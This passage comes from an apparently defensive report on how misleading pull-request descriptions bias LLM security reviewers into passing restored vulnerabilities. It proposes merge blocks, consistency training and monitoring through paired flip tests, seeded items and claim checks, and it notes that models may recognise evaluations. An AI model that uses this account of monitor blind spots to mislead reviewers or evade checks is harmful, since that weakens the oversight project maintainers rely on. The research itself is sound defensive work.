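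The benchmark favours static analysis, however, because Thornton had confirmed that such tools could detect the flaw in every program in it. An accurate hint was therefore always available. Real scanners can miss flaws, as CodeQL did with the patches that came from misleading bug reports. Thornton's keyword scoring may also have inflated the result, because a model that rejected the scanner's finding would probably still name the flaw.

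If a model receives the scanner's findings and makes the final decision, a reassuring description can still lead it to dismiss them. A project can avoid this by blocking the merge until somebody resolves the finding. The check must also parse the code, so that it ignores comments. CodeRabbit's automated search looked for a pattern in the text, and in one case it accepted a protective function that appeared only in a comment.

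Tests offer the most direct protection against restored vulnerabilities. If a project adds a test whenever it fixes a vulnerability, reversing the fix will make that test fail, regardless of how the pull request is described. An attacker could delete the test in the same pull request, so changes to security tests need separate approval. Many projects probably lack such tests, since only half of the patches aimed at past fixes clearly failed tests in the experiment by Przymus and colleagues. Asking a model to write tests is a much weaker safeguard, and the judges in the study by Moon and colleagues were still biased when asked to do so.

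Verifying authorship, for example through signed commits, addresses only the halo effect, and could strengthen it if the model trusted a change more because the author's name was confirmed. A project that verifies authors should therefore use the result to control who may merge code, and keep it out of the review prompt. To guard against false lists of passed checks, a pipeline can read the results directly from the tools and ignore any that a contributor reports.

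Alexopoulos and colleagues recommend, as an immediate measure, removing automated security review from the pipeline for contributors whom a project has no reason to trust, because its approval may create false confidence. This would remove a useful check, since the tools caught most of the restored vulnerabilities that came with plain descriptions, and a busy maintainer might have missed some of them. A project could instead let the model block changes but not approve them, and require a person to approve every change from an unfamiliar contributor. An attacker who misled the model would then avoid a warning but still need a person's approval.

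Human approval doesn't guarantee that a change is safe either, as the "hypocrite commits" to Linux showed. A maintainer who reads the model's approval before opening the diff can also be anchored by it, just as a second model can. As in alert triage, the project could withhold the model's verdict until the maintainer has decided.

### Training for verdicts that do not vary with context

All of these measures leave the model's own susceptibility in place. Training could reduce it by penalising a model whenever its verdict on the same code changes with the context. In simplified form, such training would minimise

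error(C, S) + w × difference(C, C₀, S),

where S is the code, C is a context that should not matter and C₀ is a neutral one. The first term measures how far the verdict is from the correct answer. The second measures how far it is from the verdict under the neutral context, and w sets how much that difference counts.

Both terms are necessary because a model that flags everything or passes everything has perfectly consistent verdicts. Many of the models in these experiments barely distinguished vulnerable code from fixed code even under a neutral prompt, so making them consistent would mostly preserve their errors. The training set would also need pairs of vulnerable and fixed code, to stop the model from becoming consistent by moving its threshold to one extreme.

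Shahriar and colleagues name training of this kind as the most immediate direction for future work. They did not attempt it.

*DeFrame* (2026) pursues a similar goal for fairness. It measures how much a model's apparent fairness depends on wording, such as "A is better than B" versus "B is worse than A". Existing debiasing methods improved average fairness but often left the gap between wordings in place. *DeFrame* proposes a method that encourages consistency across wordings and reports that this method reduced both overall bias and the gap.

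*DeFrame* uses three benchmarks, all of which test social bias rather than security. Its method may not transfer to security tasks, because the effect of wording depended on the task. Models were generally more vulnerable to negative wording on one benchmark and to positive wording on another. In vulnerability detection, reassurance usually does more damage than alarm, so a method tuned on fairness questions might correct for the wrong kind of wording.

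Developers have made more progress in training models against prompt injection. Thornton cites SecAlign, which reportedly reduced the success rate of injected instructions to about 0% without making the model less useful. Such training teaches a model to follow its operator and disregard commands that arrive as data. It may not work against a biasing claim, which contains no command to disregard. Work on sycophancy is more closely related. Alexopoulos and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on tuning models to agree less readily with their users, but a pull request description is not normally the user's opinion.

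Developers also have to decide which context to train a model to ignore. They could reasonably train a reviewer to give the same verdict whoever wrote the code. But a claim that another function already checks the input may be true, so the verdict should depend on what that function does. For such claims, developers would need to reward the model for finding and reading the function, and include both true and false claims in training. Otherwise the model could learn to disregard every explanation, which would have the same drawback as deleting them.

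## Monitoring a running system for biased verdicts

A defence that works for one model can fail for another, and a new model version or a reworded review prompt can change how context affects verdicts. An operator therefore needs to check for biased verdicts while the system is in use. For each review, the operator needs to log the diff, the description and other change metadata, the review prompt, the model version, the verdict and the model's reasons. The table lists five checks.

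| Check | Inputs | Computation | Alarm | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired test on live items | A submitted change with its own description and with a plain one | Flip rate in each direction | A change passes only with its own description, or flips outnumber those between repeat runs | Flaws the model misses either way |
| Seeded items | Vulnerable and fixed changes with known answers, under several descriptions | Recall and false positive rate for each description | Recall falls under one description or after an update | Attacks unlike the seeds |
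| Verdict rates by group | Logged verdicts by author group, source and model version | Share flagged in each group | A sudden change, or a gap between groups with similar code | Real differences in risk, and flips that cancel out |
| Contradictions | Description, diff, test results and issue tracker | Each claim marked supported, contradicted or unsupported | A contradicted claim, or an unsupported one that excuses a removed check | Claims about matters outside the project |
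| Audit of justifications | Sampled verdicts with reasons, and flaws people have confirmed | Share of reasons that name the real flaw | The share falls, or approvals merely repeat the description | Flaws nobody has found |

The statistics behind these checks are well established, but their use as an alarm system for security reviewers is largely untested, and there seems to be no published evaluation on live reviews. Melo and colleagues cite a system that the software company Datadog has deployed to detect malicious pull requests, but finding malicious changes is a different task from finding verdicts that depend on context. Alarm thresholds, sampling rates and rules for handling alarms are therefore guesses until an operator tries them.

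### Counting flips in each direction

A paired test sorts items by their verdicts under two contexts, A and B.

| | Flagged under B | Passed under B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged under A | a | b |
| Passed under A | c | d |

With n items in total:

flip rate towards "safe" = b / n

flip rate towards "vulnerable" = c / n

net shift = (c − b) / n

On live reviews, A could be a plain description that only names the changed files, and B the contributor's own description. Then b counts the dangerous flips, which are changes that the model would have flagged but passed after reading the contributor's description. Dividing b by a + b instead of n gives the share of detections that the contributor's description suppressed.

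In the experiment by Shahriar and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 435 vulnerable functions, each attributed once to a junior developer and once to a security engineer. Twelve verdicts (2.8%) changed to "safe" and 15 (3.4%) changed to "vulnerable". In total, 6.2% of the verdicts changed, but the net shift was only 0.7%.

McNemar's exact test, which uses only the changed verdicts, treats each flip like a coin toss. If context favours neither direction, a flip is equally likely to go either way. With m = b + c flips, and k as the smaller of b and c, the two-sided p-value is

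p = 2 × [C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k)] / 2ᵐ,

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i flips out of m. If the two counts are equal, the formula gives more than 1 and p is simply 1.

For Claude, 27 verdicts changed (m = 27), 12 in one direction (k = 12) and 15 in the other. A coin tossed 27 times can produce 134,217,728 different sequences, and 47,050,564 of them, a share of 0.35, contain 12 heads or fewer. Doubling that share gives p ≈ 0.70, so a split at least as uneven as 12 to 15 would happen about 70% of the time by chance. There is no evidence of a net shift, but an operator who watched only the net shift or the p-value would miss the 27 changed verdicts.

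GPT 5.2 changed almost the same number of verdicts in this comparison, but its 28 flips split 23 to 5 (p ≈ 0.001). With the other pair of authors, a veteran contributor and a newcomer, its flips split 15 to 11 (p ≈ 0.56).

The test also needs at least six flips to reach the usual 5% threshold, because five flips in the same direction give p = 0.06 and six give p = 0.03. If 2% of verdicts flip, a team needs about 300 pairs to expect six flips.

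### Separating context from random variation

The operator has to repeat the reviews without changing the context to tell whether Claude's 27 flips came from the author's name or from the model's inconsistency.

Suppose a model flags a certain item with probability p under context A and q under context B. Two runs under A disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs under B with probability 2q(1 − q). One run under each context disagrees with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average disagreement within a context from the disagreement between contexts leaves

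p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − p(1 − p) − q(1 − q) = (p − q)².

This excess is zero for an item only if context makes no difference to that item. The excess is a square, so an item that context pushes towards "safe" and one that context pushes towards "vulnerable" both add to the total, whereas they cancel in the net shift.

The numbers of repeat flips in this table are invented, to show two situations that could lie behind Claude's 27 flips.

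| | A consistent model | An inconsistent model |
|---|---|---|
| Flips between the two authors | 27 | 27 |
| Flips between two runs with the junior developer | 5 | 24 |
| Flips between two runs with the engineer | 7 | 26 |
| Excess over the average repeat | 21 | 2 |

The author's name explains most of the flipped verdicts in the consistent model but almost none in the inconsistent one, where the operator's main problem is that the reviewer gives different answers to the same question.

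Chance affects the excess too. To allow for this, the operator can shuffle the context labels among each item's four verdicts, recalculate the excess, and repeat both steps a few thousand times. If shuffled labels rarely produce an excess as large as the observed one, context probably had an effect.

Shahriar and colleagues report that results varied between their three repeat runs by an average standard deviation of 3.33 percentage points, or about six of the 180 vulnerable functions in that test. Opposite flips cancel out in the totals, so this figure doesn't measure how many of Claude's individual flips were random.

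*When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) shows how much repeats can matter. It tested four code reviewers: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Grok-4.3, Mistral-medium-3.5 and GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex tool. They estimated the probability that a proposed patch would fail its tests, then accepted or rejected the patch. The patches addressed problems in open-source Python projects, with one passing and one failing patch for each problem.

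The team changed only the part of the prompt that stated how harmful each mistake would be. One version treated accepting a bad patch as just as harmful as rejecting a good one. The other treated it as ten times as harmful and gave a correspondingly lower threshold for rejection. Greater harm justifies rejecting more patches, but it should not raise the estimated probability that a particular patch will fail.

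The estimates still moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average, depending on the reviewer. Repeating an unchanged prompt also moved them a great deal. After the team subtracted that movement, only 2.0 to 6.8 points remained, and for DeepSeek the remainder could be zero. Without the repeats, an operator would have blamed the cost statement for the whole change. On average, Grok's estimates rose slightly, while those of the other three reviewers fell.

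Mistral sometimes gave the rejection threshold itself as its estimate. When it was given reassuring evidence from a second model, it did this in 37 of 80 cases where the prompt contained the threshold and in none of the 80 matched cases where it didn't. This looks like anchoring, but Kudum and colleagues could not rule out that the model simply copied the number, or that it chose an action first and then a number to fit it.

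Probabilities are useful for monitoring because they can shift before any verdict flips. But if an operator changes the stated costs, the meaning of the reviewer's probabilities may also change, making old and new scores hard to compare. Kudum and colleagues suggest asking the reviewer for the risk without mentioning costs, then applying the threshold in ordinary code.

To measure the harm, they applied the same strict threshold to the probabilities from both prompts. The probabilities from the equal-cost prompt led to smaller losses for all four reviewers. For GPT-5.5, the loss per problem fell from 3.53 to 1.08. However, the losses were smaller mainly because the reviewers accepted at most 2.25% of the patches with these probabilities. Rejecting every patch would have given a loss of 1.00 per problem.

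### Paired tests on live changes

In the comparison version, a short, neutral description is a better control than no description. Deleting the whole description shortens the prompt and may remove any mention of the code's author, and some models flag less code when no author appears. The two versions should also run close together in time and in random order, so that an update to the model is not mistaken for an effect of context.

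An operator can also add a fixed cue to a sample of past changes. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) describes such cues for models that compare two pieces of code. One cue presents the first piece as coming from a trusted source and the second as anonymous, and another attaches a long self-justifying note to only one piece. Unlike contributors' own descriptions, a fixed cue lets the operator compare results from month to month, though the results measure only the model's response to that cue.

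A flip on a live change shows that the verdict depends on the description, but that description may be true. An alarm should therefore lead to a check of the claim that changed the verdict. The alarm alone is not a reason to reject the contribution.

Redaction restored detection in 28 of the 32 successful attacks by Alexopoulos and colleagues, so comparing the verdicts on the original and redacted versions would probably have exposed most of them. The false alarm rate of this comparison on honest changes is unknown.

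The false alarm rate matters because malicious changes are rare. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 reviews, 10 concern malicious changes. The paired test raises an alarm for 8 of those 10 and for 5%, or about 50, of the other 990, which concern harmless changes.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 8 | about 50 | about 58 |
| No alarm | 2 | about 940 | about 942 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

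Only 8 of about 58 alarms are real, or 14%. If just one change in 1,000 were malicious, the share would fall below 2%.

Even if only 14% of the alarms are correct, they could be useful, since reviewing the 58 flagged changes uncovers eight of the ten malicious ones. At 20 minutes per alarm, that takes about 19 hours. A team with the time might accept this, but a volunteer project would probably start ignoring the alarms.

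Repeating the pair before alerting anyone would remove some of the false alarms. If 7 of the 8 real flips and 15 of the 50 false ones occur again, the share of real alarms rises to 7 in 22, or 32%, but one more attack is missed. Repetition helps only with flips caused by random variation. If an honest description gives the model a good reason to change its verdict, the verdict will probably change again.

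### Seeding changes with known answers

The correct verdict on a live change is rarely known, so the operator can't use a flip rate to measure how many vulnerabilities the system misses. To measure that, the operator restores known vulnerabilities in private copies of a project, submits them to the review system under plain and reassuring descriptions, and calculates recall for each type of description. The operator also submits the fixed versions to measure the false positive rate.

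The operator can use both rates to calculate d′, the system's ability to discriminate, and c, its readiness to flag. If an update changes only c, a different threshold or prompt may correct the problem. If d′ falls, returning to the old version is safer.

Small sets of seeds give imprecise results. With 100 vulnerable seeds and a true recall of 80%, chance can move the measured recall by about 8 points either way, so a five-point drop would easily go unnoticed. With 400 seeds, the margin is about 4 points. Running the same seeds before and after an update and applying McNemar's test to the changed verdicts is more sensitive than comparing two separate sets, because both versions are tested on equally difficult code.

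Seeds made from public vulnerabilities may be easier to detect than new attacks, since a model could have seen those vulnerabilities in training. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) notes that some models have detected that they were being evaluated. An operator can reduce both problems by keeping the seeds private, replacing them regularly and giving them the same format as ordinary contributions.

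A seeded change must never reach the real code, so the review system needs a block on merging that doesn't depend on the model. If the test includes maintainers, they should agree to it beforehand, because sending seeded changes to people who think the changes are genuine would repeat the "hypocrite commits" sent to Linux.

### Comparing verdict rates between groups

Verdict rates are the easiest of these measures to collect because they need no extra reviews. The operator groups logged verdicts by author group, by source (such as company staff, outside contributors or automated agents) and by model version, then tracks the share of changes flagged in each group.

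Suppose a reviewer flags 20% of newcomers' changes and 12% of those from established contributors. The gap could come from a halo effect, or newcomers could be submitting more vulnerable code, as they did in the 2014 data on open-source projects. Comparing changes of similar size in similar parts of the project helps separate the two explanations. A paired test separates them better. The operator takes a random sample of changes from both groups, swaps the authors' details and counts how many verdicts change.

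An equal rate is no proof of fairness either, because opposite flips can cancel out.

A shift in the flag rate is easier to interpret when it follows a model update. If the share of changes flagged drops from 15% to 9% in the week after an update, the operator can run some earlier changes through both versions and compare the verdicts. If the provider no longer offers the old version, the operator can only compare the new model's verdicts with stored verdicts on a fixed set of changes.

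Frequent comparisons produce false alarms. An operator who tests ten groups every week at the 5% significance level should expect 26 false alarms a year. At the 0.1% level, the expected number falls to about one every two years, but only large shifts will then raise an alarm quickly. Small groups also slow detection, so a project with five newcomers a week may need months to notice a shift.

### Checking descriptions and reasons

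Some attacks leave a contradiction that a program can find. A pull request's description may mention new tests when the diff contains none, or list a dozen harmless edits when the diff only deletes a security check. Melo and colleagues recommend extracting the claims from a pull request, then checking each against the diff, the surrounding code, the tests, the commit history or outside evidence.

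Their results suggest that this check should run on every change. GPT-5.4-nano often rejected changes whose descriptions mentioned nonexistent tests. But it compared the description with the list of changed files about three times as often when the description listed many harmless edits as when the description cited an expert's assessment. If the reviewing model decides when to verify, the description can influence that decision too.

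A monitor can also have information that the reviewer lacks. For example, if a description cites an earlier review, a script connected to the project's issue tracker could check whether that review exists, who approved the change and which code the review covered.

Claims about how the program works are harder to check, because a person or a model has to trace them through the code. A model in this role is likely to raise false alarms, since deepseek-chat also rejected many true warnings in Liu and Gao's study. Honest contributors also write careless descriptions or forget to update them after revising the code.

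An auditor can also count how often the model's explanation for flagging a change names the real flaw, a measure similar to the security-reason rate in *SEVRA-BENCH*. Two people should independently label each explanation by comparing it with flaws that developers later confirmed or that the operator seeded. If the model flags a larger share of changes but a smaller share of its explanations are correct, context has probably made it more likely to flag changes without helping it find flaws.

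Approvals deserve the same attention, because a suppressed detection looks like an ordinary approval. Melo and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-nano often repeated the contributor's explanation word for word when it approved a change. An operator could measure how much wording an approval shares with the description and check the approval against the agent's activity log. An approval is worth a second look if it cites a protection elsewhere in the project but the agent never opened any other file.

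This would miss a model that paraphrases, and it would sometimes flag a short, correct approval. A sound explanation also does not prove that the verdict came from it.

### Cost, sampling and responsibility for alarms

A full paired test with repeats needs four reviews of each change, two with the original description and two with the plain one. The system already does one of these, so testing every change quadruples the number of reviews, while testing one in ten raises it by 30%.

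A random sample is enough to estimate how often context changes verdicts, but a 10% sample will include only about one in ten attacks. To catch attacks before they merge, the operator can concentrate the sample on changes that the model has approved, that come from unfamiliar accounts and that touch login, permissions or input handling. Some of the sample should remain random. Otherwise, the operator learns nothing about the other changes, and an attacker who works out the selection rule can avoid being checked. To estimate how often context changes verdicts overall, the operator has to give more weight to changes that were less likely to be sampled.

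A second model used to sort the alarms may still flag many false ones. In a similar role in the study by Kudum and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash warned about 54.5% of the failing patches in the test set and 35% of the passing ones. If only 1% of patches were failures and these rates stayed the same, fewer than 2% of its warnings would be correct. Combining its scores with those of GPT-5.5 improved accuracy only slightly, and the improvement could be due to chance.

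An alarm about one change should go to a maintainer who can stop the merge. The maintainer should see the diff and the disputed claim before the model's verdict, to avoid anchoring on the verdict. An alarm about the whole system, such as a fall in recall on seeded items, should go to whoever controls the model and the prompt. They can return to an earlier version or stop the model from approving changes until they find the cause.

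These decisions are easier to make in advance. At workshops that Rao and colleagues describe, one participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". The operator should also record how each alarm ended. After a few months, the operator can use those records to calculate what share of the alarms were real, replacing guesses like the 14% in the example.

The logs create a risk because they may contain unpublished vulnerabilities, private code and information about how the system treats named contributors. Rao and colleagues list security and privacy among the barriers to monitoring. A team can reduce this risk by restricting access, replacing names with group labels where possible and deleting old records.

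### Proposed frameworks and standards

Operators have no standard flip rate to meet. Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops and a review of 87 papers to write a document for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which lists gaps and open questions but does not prescribe a test. Workshop participants reported a lack of trusted standards and said it was often unclear what to monitor and how. One said that measuring uncertainty was underappreciated, and the large variation between repeat runs supports this view.

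The document divides monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Biased verdicts fit several of them. A drop in recall after an update is a functionality problem. It becomes a security problem if an attacker exploits it, and a human factors problem if an analyst accepts the resulting verdict. An organisation that gives each category to a different team could easily leave nobody responsible for the whole sequence.

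*CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (Aydin, 2025) extends the traditional security goals of confidentiality, integrity and availability (CIA) to address manipulated reasoning. It adds trust, meaning that someone can validate a system's claims, and autonomy, meaning that people keep their own judgement. It also proposes "cognitive penetration testing", in which testers try to mislead a model's reasoning before deployment. Aydin's experiments compare normal operation, an attack, and the same attack with a defence in place.

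Two of his seven categories of weakness are close to the biases in security reviewers. "Source interference" means accepting false claims from the context, and "attention hijacking" includes giving different recommendations for equivalent situations because of how someone presents them. The risk score for each category is

risk = norm(E × I × κ),

where E is the attack's median success rate, I is its impact and κ reflects how much the tested models differ. The function norm rescales the results so that the lowest category gets 0 and the highest gets 10.

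This rescaling makes the scores hard to interpret. "Identity confusion" has a risk of 0, although the attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time, because the other six categories scored higher. If Aydin had left that category out, source interference would have been the lowest and its score would have dropped from 5.21 to 0, without any change in how the models behaved. He also set the impact to 1 throughout, so an invented citation counts as much as a wrong decision.

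The scores feed into deployment rules, such as requiring further safeguards for scores above 9, but Aydin offers these thresholds only as an illustration. The data come from his two earlier studies, one with 151 people and one with 12,180 trials on seven model architectures. The trials measured outcomes such as invented citations, drifting opinions and accepted planted errors, so the scores can't replace tests of a code reviewer or a triage system.

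His most useful finding for an operator is that defences can backfire. Prompts telling models to verify information made no difference to source interference in the best case and increased errors by 135% in the worst. The extra instructions in the simulated scanner had similarly mixed effects. A penetration test should therefore measure each model with and without the defence.

Aydin also matches his categories to two widely used references. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications is a software security foundation's list of major risks, and MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. He places attention hijacking under prompt injection in the 2025 OWASP list and under jailbreaking (getting around a model's safety restrictions) in ATLAS. He matches source interference to weaknesses in stored reference data and improper handling of output in the OWASP list, and to poisoned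 training data and indirect prompt injection in ATLAS.

A false but ordinary-looking statement about a pull request fits none of these entries well, because it contains no instruction and doesn't have to involve training data or a reference database. Aydin chose the closest matches himself, so his mapping is only indirect evidence of how the two references treat biasing claims. Still, a team that tests only for the entries he matched could pass every test without measuring a flip rate.

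CogSLLaM, a design that Mator and colleagues propose, would monitor the model's output on the reader's behalf, looking for false information, wording that distorts the meaning, and formatting that gives a point undue importance. To check the information, the system would extract the claims in a summary and in its source documents, map which claims support or contradict one another, and compare the two maps. In their example, it would flag a summary that reports a "widespread" intrusion campaign against US energy infrastructure when the sources support unauthorised access at only two regional utilities.

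Mator and colleagues discuss uses in vulnerability triage and incident response, where such a comparison could catch a summary that omits an attack or softens its description. It would help less when the source itself contains a biasing claim. If an intruder's text explains an attack as routine maintenance and the summary repeats this accurately, the two maps match. The system would need independent evidence, such as a maintenance schedule or the device's own records, to discover that the explanation is false.
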